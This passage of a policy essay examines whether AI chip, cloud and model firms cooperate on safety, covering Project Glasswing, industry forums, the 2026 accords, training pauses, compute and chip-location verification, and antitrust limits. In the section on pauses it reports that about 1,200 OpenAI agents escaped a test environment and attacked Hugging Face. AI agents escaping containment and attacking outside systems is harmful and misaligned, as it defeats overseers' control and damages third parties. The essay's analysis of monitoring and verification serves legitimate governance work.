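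Capacity limits can remove this effect. If the factories can make only 0.2 units, the firms sell 0.2 whether or not they merge, and the merger changes only how they divide the profit. If the limit is 0.3, the separate firms sell 0.25 and the merged firm sells 0.3. During the current memory shortage, a merger between a chip designer and a cloud provider would therefore add little output at first, but it would give them more reason to pay for new factories. Competition also limits real firms' mark-ups in these layers, and so the effect of merging.

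Firms can get much of this extra output without merging. Tsoy points out that a per-unit fee discourages use, while a fixed subscription doesn't. Large purchase commitments work similarly, because once a lab has promised to pay for capacity, training another model on it adds little to the lab's bill.

A merger can also slow a firm down. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a merger between a developer and the firm that deploys its model. The merger removes the licence fee between them and makes it more worthwhile to adapt the model. But if the merged firm has to use its own model, it can't switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt.

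### A backlash that reaches every layer

The American midterm elections in November 2026 give some idea of what R could look like. Stanciuc (2026) counted 40 losses for data centres in 41 local and state ballot votes (*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 support stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to the Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026).

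Democrats critical of data centres won in Texas, Georgia and Ohio, which together have more than 40 per cent of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower expectations for the company's capacity in 2027. Anthropic had already warned investors that moratoriums could delay or prevent construction it needs.

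Because the firms depend on one another, such a loss spreads along the supply chain. If a state blocks a data centre, the cloud provider orders fewer chips, and Nvidia then needs less memory and less of TSMC's capacity. So even ASML, which has no data centre in Texas, has a reason to care about the backlash.

But voters were mostly reacting to electricity prices and water use, though they also worried about hacking and job losses. OpenAI responded with commitments to the communities where it builds. A backlash gives firms a reason to reduce the harms that voters notice, but a small chance of a disaster that has never happened is hard to notice. Firms can also reduce R without making anyone safer, by lobbying against regulation.

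### The best case for the premise

The argument for premise 5 is strongest for the few firms that supply almost everyone. Suppose a backlash would cost the industry $100 billion, and a $10 billion safety measure would prevent it. If 20 firms split the loss equally, each would lose $5 billion, so none would pay for the measure alone. A dominant supplier that would lose $30 billion would gain by paying for the whole measure itself, even though everyone else would benefit for free.

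Such a supplier also has a lot to lose later. About $321 billion of Nvidia's supply commitments falls due after January 2027. ASML and TSMC have each been in business for about four decades and invest in machines and factories that take years to pay off. After a backlash, firms might have to sell AI hardware at the low prices that Rungcharoenkitkul expects in a bust.

Even an unlikely backlash can therefore outweigh the profit from a shortcut. The supplier's calculated gain, at a 74.8 per cent margin, was about $0.55 billion before any reaction. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter to October. If the shortcut made a backlash costing one quarter's income 0.9 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would exceed the gain.

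Every layer also has an interest in security. A lab doesn't want its model stolen, a cloud provider doesn't want intruders in its data centre, and a chip designer doesn't want attackers to get in through its hardware. The same protections make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, so security is the part of safety where the firms' interests and the public's overlap most.

Suppliers may also be well placed to promote safety. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers of computing power help regulators by screening their customers, much as banks do. Providers able to support frontier AI are far fewer than banks, and each typically serves several AI firms. A supplier that set the same safety conditions for every lab would also reduce each lab's fear of falling behind by being cautious.

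For this case to succeed, several things would have to hold:

- The supplier must expect a serious accident to bring a reaction against the whole industry, and not just against the lab responsible. If customers simply moved to another lab, the supplier would lose little.
- It must be able to detect a shortcut in time. A cloud provider can measure how much computing power a lab uses, but that doesn't reveal whether the lab tested its model properly.
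- It must be able to refuse service without losing the lab to a competitor. Cloud providers could agree on common conditions, but competition law may restrict agreements between competitors to refuse a customer.
- Prevention must cost the supplier less than the loss it expects to avoid, including any sales it gives up while labs slow down.

Even then, the supplier's incentive is limited, because its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Nvidia was worth about $5.1 trillion in mid-September 2026. If an accident did $50 trillion of harm, Nvidia's shareholders could bear at most about a tenth of it, so the company would have no financial reason to take the rest into account.

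## What chip, cloud and model companies have done together on safety

Chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs have depended heavily on one another for several years, so if mutual dependence leads firms to cooperate on safety, some of that cooperation should already exist. Joint projects and declarations are common, but many commit the firms involved to little. Four questions help to sort them: did the action join firms from different layers of the supply chain, did any firm give something up, could one partner enforce it against another, and did it last?

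The first question matters because the argument is about firms that supply each other, so an agreement only between rival labs would not be evidence for it.

### Project Glasswing

The clearest case of cooperation across layers began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave early access to organisations that could use the model to repair important software, instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Apple, which design chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power.

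One of the first flaws found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It values the free use at its own prices, so providing it costs Anthropic less than the stated value if those prices include a profit. Keeping the model off general sale may have cost Anthropic more than the free use and donations.

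Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part of the work. According to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026), the project later grew to roughly 200 partners.

Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger five months after the launch. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger listed only 2,736, and maintainers had fixed 202. Anthropic had withdrawn 245. A low count early on is not surprising, because someone has to confirm each finding and then persuade a maintainer, often a volunteer, to deal with it. But the security expert Bruce Schneier objects in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds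 the details outsiders would need to judge the results.

Glasswing therefore meets the definition of safety cooperation, though it has benefited the public less so far than the number of discoveries suggests. It is weaker evidence that the companies cooperated because they depend on each other. The launch partners include the bank JPMorganChase but not TSMC, ASML or the memory makers, without which Anthropic would have no chips to run on. The partners all own, maintain or protect software that many people rely on, so Nvidia might well have joined even if it had never supplied Anthropic with a chip.

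Anthropic controlled access to the model and could have excluded a partner that misused it, but the partners had no similar power over Anthropic. The partners agreed to share information with each other only as far as they were able. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but on 6 October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into one tier of its own programme for security professionals.

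### Forums and joint promises

The longest-lasting joint body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the forum's *Membership* page, a member must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support the forum financially for at least three years.

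Three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members run large clouds, and Amazon's representative comes from its cloud business, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). But the forum admits them because they develop or deploy frontier models, not because they supply the labs, so TSMC and ASML would not qualify.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list includes a March 2025 agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in frontier AI, and a February 2026 update on its progress. A member that tells its rivals about a weakness probably gives up an advantage over them. In February 2026, the forum also published a briefing on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. Preventing this serves a lab's own interests by protecting its investment, but it can also stop people from making copies that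 lack the original's safeguards.

Other bodies include chipmakers as well as cloud and model companies. The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in July 2024, had Nvidia, Intel, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as members from the start. It develops guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft and tampering, a part of safety that each firm already has good reason to pay for. NIST (2024), the American standards agency, listed Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the members of a government consortium on AI safety. The list also includes Mastercard and the New York Public Library, so membership shows little about the relationship between a chipmaker and a lab.

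The best-known agreement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Donald Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company promises to do four things:

- monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical weapons
- give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works
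- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it as well
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee both.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could choose a much stricter auditor than another.

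AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, points out that the document has no penalties or deadlines and argues that the signatories already had all four kinds of check. There are now some deadlines, but still no penalties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

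Many of the same companies made a similar promise in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection told the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. Nvidia joined them that September. The new accord covers each company's controls as well as its models, but the earlier promise evidently left the issue unresolved.

Although Nvidia signed the accord, it isn't really an agreement between layers of the supply chain. Each company is responsible only for its own technology, and Nvidia signed as a company that also develops models. None of the four commitments requires Nvidia to check how customers use its chips, or to stop supplying a signatory that breaks the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers, didn't sign.

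In November 2026, ten AI companies joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names four of the companies, Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which are model developers. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

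| Joint effort | Layers joined | Cost to members | Enforcement by a partner | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Chips, cloud, models | Mainly Anthropic's | Anthropic controlled access | Six months, then part of Anthropic's own programme |
| Frontier Model Forum | Cloud, models | Funding, staff and shared information | Conditions of entry | Since July 2023 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Chips, cloud, models | Funding and staff | None known | Since July 2024 |
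| White House accord | Chips, cloud, models | Audits and oversight | None | Since September 2026 |
| Paris call | Mainly models | Access for testers | Unclear | Since November 2026 |

The safety efforts that extend to chip companies mostly concern security or leave each company to supervise itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they want to create a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, but the most obvious link among the three is that they compete to build the best model.

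### Disputes between partners

Nvidia and Anthropic have disagreed openly for years about selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic favours strict American export controls because it regards Chinese access to the best chips as a security risk, while Nvidia wants to sell there. In spring 2025, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and shipped them alongside live lobsters, accounts that Nvidia dismissed as tall tales.

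About six months later, Nvidia nevertheless agreed to invest in Anthropic. The dispute continued, and in January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Even so, the two companies were working together on Glasswing in April.

By July they disagreed again, this time over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting such models. Google and OpenAI added their names later, but Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia then launched an alliance that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities".

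Supporters of open models point out that defenders can inspect and adapt them. Critics worry that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. Nvidia and Microsoft had both agreed to invest in Anthropic, but neither investment brought the companies to a common view on open models. They oppose each other on issues where their interests differ, even as they cooperate on others.

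A dispute with the Pentagon supports the argument better. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. ITPro reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple supported Anthropic's legal action, but doesn't name Nvidia.

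Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent computing power to Anthropic and have agreed to invest in it. They also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so they took some risk by siding with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Partners whose financial interests are tied should behave this way. The dispute began over limits that Anthropic had set partly for safety.

But a company might oppose the designation without supporting those limits, only because it fears the same treatment. That may be why Apple, which isn't one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, joined in. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the Pentagon's announcement, saying that it kept similar limits.

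### Who pays for a pause

A lab that pauses training gives up something valuable, so a pause is a good test of whether its suppliers will help. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and slowed other development. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, and Anthropic also paused some training in this period.

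Holland & Knight's account of OpenAI's pause describes no role for Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or any other supplier, though a supplier may have privately asked for the pause or objected to it.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support the development of tools for slowing down together, but made no request of chipmakers or cloud providers.

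Whether a pause hurts a supplier depends on its contract. Many large contracts for computing power are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the capacity even if it does not use it. CoreWeave described its contracts this way when it went public in 2025, and such contracts had provided about 96 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

Suppose a lab has committed to pay $26 billion a year for computing capacity, or $1 billion every two weeks. It pauses training for two weeks and uses most of the freed capacity to serve customers, but a fifth of its total capacity goes unused.

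| Contract | Lab pays for unused capacity | Cloud provider's lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for use | 0 | $200 million |
| Take-or-pay | $200 million | 0 |
| Take-or-pay, with payment for unused capacity delayed a year | $200 million, a year later | 0, but about $12 million in interest |

Under a take-or-pay contract, the cloud provider has little immediate reason to object to a short pause. Nvidia has already sold the chips, so it loses nothing unless the pause reduces later orders.

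The last row is hypothetical and assumes interest at 6 per cent. A provider that wanted to encourage caution could offer such a delay whenever an independent evaluator confirmed that a lab had paused for safety. The lab would still owe the full bill but would have more time to pay it. Companies publish few terms of these contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether any include a similar clause.

### What cloud providers could check

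Besides tolerating pauses, providers of computing power could take on four roles described in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 paper that proposed screening customers as banks do. They could secure models against theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what customers do with it, and enforce rules by withdrawing service.

The records are the easiest part. The amount of computation in a training run is roughly

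C = n × f × u × t

where n is the number of chips, f is the number of operations each can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and t is the time in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that. In 30 days, they do about 10²⁶ operations. An American executive order of 2023 used that figure as the threshold above which developers had to report a training run.

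A cloud provider knows roughly how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, so it could warn a regulator when that customer approaches the threshold. But a customer could split the work between two providers so that neither sees enough computing to warn the regulator. This is a reason for providers to report to a single authority instead of each keeping its own records.

To judge whether the resulting model is safe, the provider or an independent evaluator would also need access to it or to the lab's test results.

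### Following chips from the factory

Chips could also be tracked from the moment they leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make AI chips, while a lab could divide a training run among many small sites. If a foundry made a million chips and inspectors could find only 960,000, the missing 40,000 could do the training run above in 75 days, so even a 4 per cent gap might matter.

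Inspectors could count chips and install cameras at data centres now, if they had permission to enter. A less intrusive method is to have each chip report its location. A server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the distance to the chip is at most

d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of it. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the chip's location. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its replies, but it can look closer only if someone extracts its key and answers from another place. Scher and Thiergart therefore regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

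A chip's location doesn't show what it is doing. One way to check is to account for its time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a forbidden training run would take 2 million, and inspectors can confirm legitimate uses for 6 million, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for the run. But ten such data centres working together would have 12 million unexplained chip-hours, more than enough for it.

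Another approach limits how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. Chips training one model have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering customers mostly involves sending text. A group of, say, 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow external one could answer questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, although inspectors would need physical access to the data centre.

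Most of the methods examined were not ready in 2024 and needed years of development. They were also designed for intergovernmental agreements with strong political support. A company checking a customer would have less authority than a government, but it would usually face a less determined opponent than a state.

### What is in force

So far, chipmakers have acted as gatekeepers more because of law than because of cooperation. American export controls prevent Nvidia from selling its best chips to many Chinese customers, and Nvidia has lobbied against them. The US government imposed these controls for national security, and they don't require chip buyers to train their models safely.

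Attempts to give cloud providers similar duties have made less progress. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. It had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. California's bill SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough capacity to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' use of the cluster. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

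| Measure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exports of advanced chips | American law | In force |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Proposed federal rule | Not final by January 2025 |
| Checks on customers training very large models | Californian bill | Vetoed |
| Software that reports a chip's location | Nvidia | Optional for customers |
| Bans on certain uses of cloud services | Suppliers' contracts | In force, but hard to monitor |

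Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, which shows that a chipmaker can build such a tool without being legally required to. But a smuggler is unlikely to install it voluntarily.

Cloud providers can enforce their contract terms by withdrawing services. In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after finding evidence that supported journalists' reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians, which its terms prohibit. Microsoft's own checks had not uncovered the use. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

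### Customers who can leave

A supplier that imposes safety conditions may lose the customer to a competitor. Suppose a condition costs a lab $300 million a year, and moving to another cloud provider would cost a one-time $1 billion. If the lab expects to need the capacity for two years, it will accept the condition, because complying costs $600 million. If it expects to need the capacity for five years, it will move, because complying costs $1.5 billion.

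The suppliers that are hardest to replace can therefore impose the strictest conditions. Unfortunately, they also see the least of what labs do.

| Supplier | Customer's alternatives | What it can easily observe |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | None for the most advanced machines | Which factories have its machines |
| TSMC | Few, and switching takes years | How many chips of each design it makes |
| Nvidia | Some, but supply is short | Who buys its chips first |
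| Cloud provider | Several | How much capacity each customer uses, and when |

ASML could hardly tell a careful lab from a careless one, and its machines print chips for both. If it stopped supplying TSMC to punish a single lab, it would harm every other lab and thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI. A cloud provider could act against one lab with much less harm to everyone else, but that lab can often rent from another provider.

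Suppliers could solve this problem by using their customers' dependence on them to pass conditions down the chain. Nvidia could, for example, sell chips only to cloud providers that screen their customers. A lab would then face the same rule at every cloud provider that used Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's strong position during the chip shortage makes this more feasible, but cloud providers with their own chips could use those to avoid the rule.

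### Antitrust law

If all cloud providers agreed on the same conditions, a lab couldn't escape the conditions by switching providers, but competition law restricts such agreements. Under the American Sherman Act, courts can treat an agreement between competitors to limit output or slow innovation as an illegal restraint of trade. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this a serious risk for "pacing agreements", in which labs would slow development together until safety research catches up.

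Companies that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this argument because the law doesn't allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

Companies have some antitrust protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For qualifying joint research, courts must weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the authorities face lower damages. Joint work on a safety test could qualify more easily than a promise to delay the next model. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial and thinks government involvement, and possibly a new legal exemption, will be important.

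American courts are generally more tolerant of agreements between a supplier and its customer than of agreements between competitors. A cloud provider that decides alone to require safety tests from its customers therefore faces much less antitrust risk than three providers that make that decision together. Mutual dependence is supposed to produce cooperation between suppliers and customers, which is the kind antitrust law restricts least. This makes antitrust law a less likely explanation for why so few such requirements appear in the public record.

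This tolerance has limits. If Nvidia persuaded each cloud provider to accept a rule by assuring it that the others would too, a court might treat this as an agreement among the providers, with Nvidia as the go-between. A dominant supplier also takes a legal risk if its safety rule happens to exclude a competitor.

Regulators may be suspicious of joint safety work in any case. AI Central reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors with compliance costs. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over how they disclose and contain problems with their agents. The FTC may therefore want labs to control their models better but object to some of the ways they could cooperate to do so.

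### Private control over research

Even a lawful and effective system of checks would give a few companies great power over who can do AI research. Cen and colleagues note that those who control scarce resources at the top of the supply chain can set prices and indirectly control risks further down. This would also let them decide which risks count. A provider might turn away a university group studying how models deceive people because the work looked dangerous, yet accept riskier work from a well-known lab.

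The conflict of interest is greatest when the supplier is also a rival. If Google demanded to see Anthropic's unreleased models before renting it chips, Google would learn a competitor's plans. Anthropic might reasonably refuse even if it had no safety problems to hide.

An independent evaluator could reduce this problem. In Amodei's pacing proposal, outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access similar to its employees'. A cloud provider could require a lab to accept such an evaluator, who would tell the provider only the conclusion, such as whether the lab had completed its tests before a release.

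Hardware could also let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that can restrict a computation to code that both the evaluator and the model's developer have approved. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and that tests of many important properties of AI models are still unreliable.
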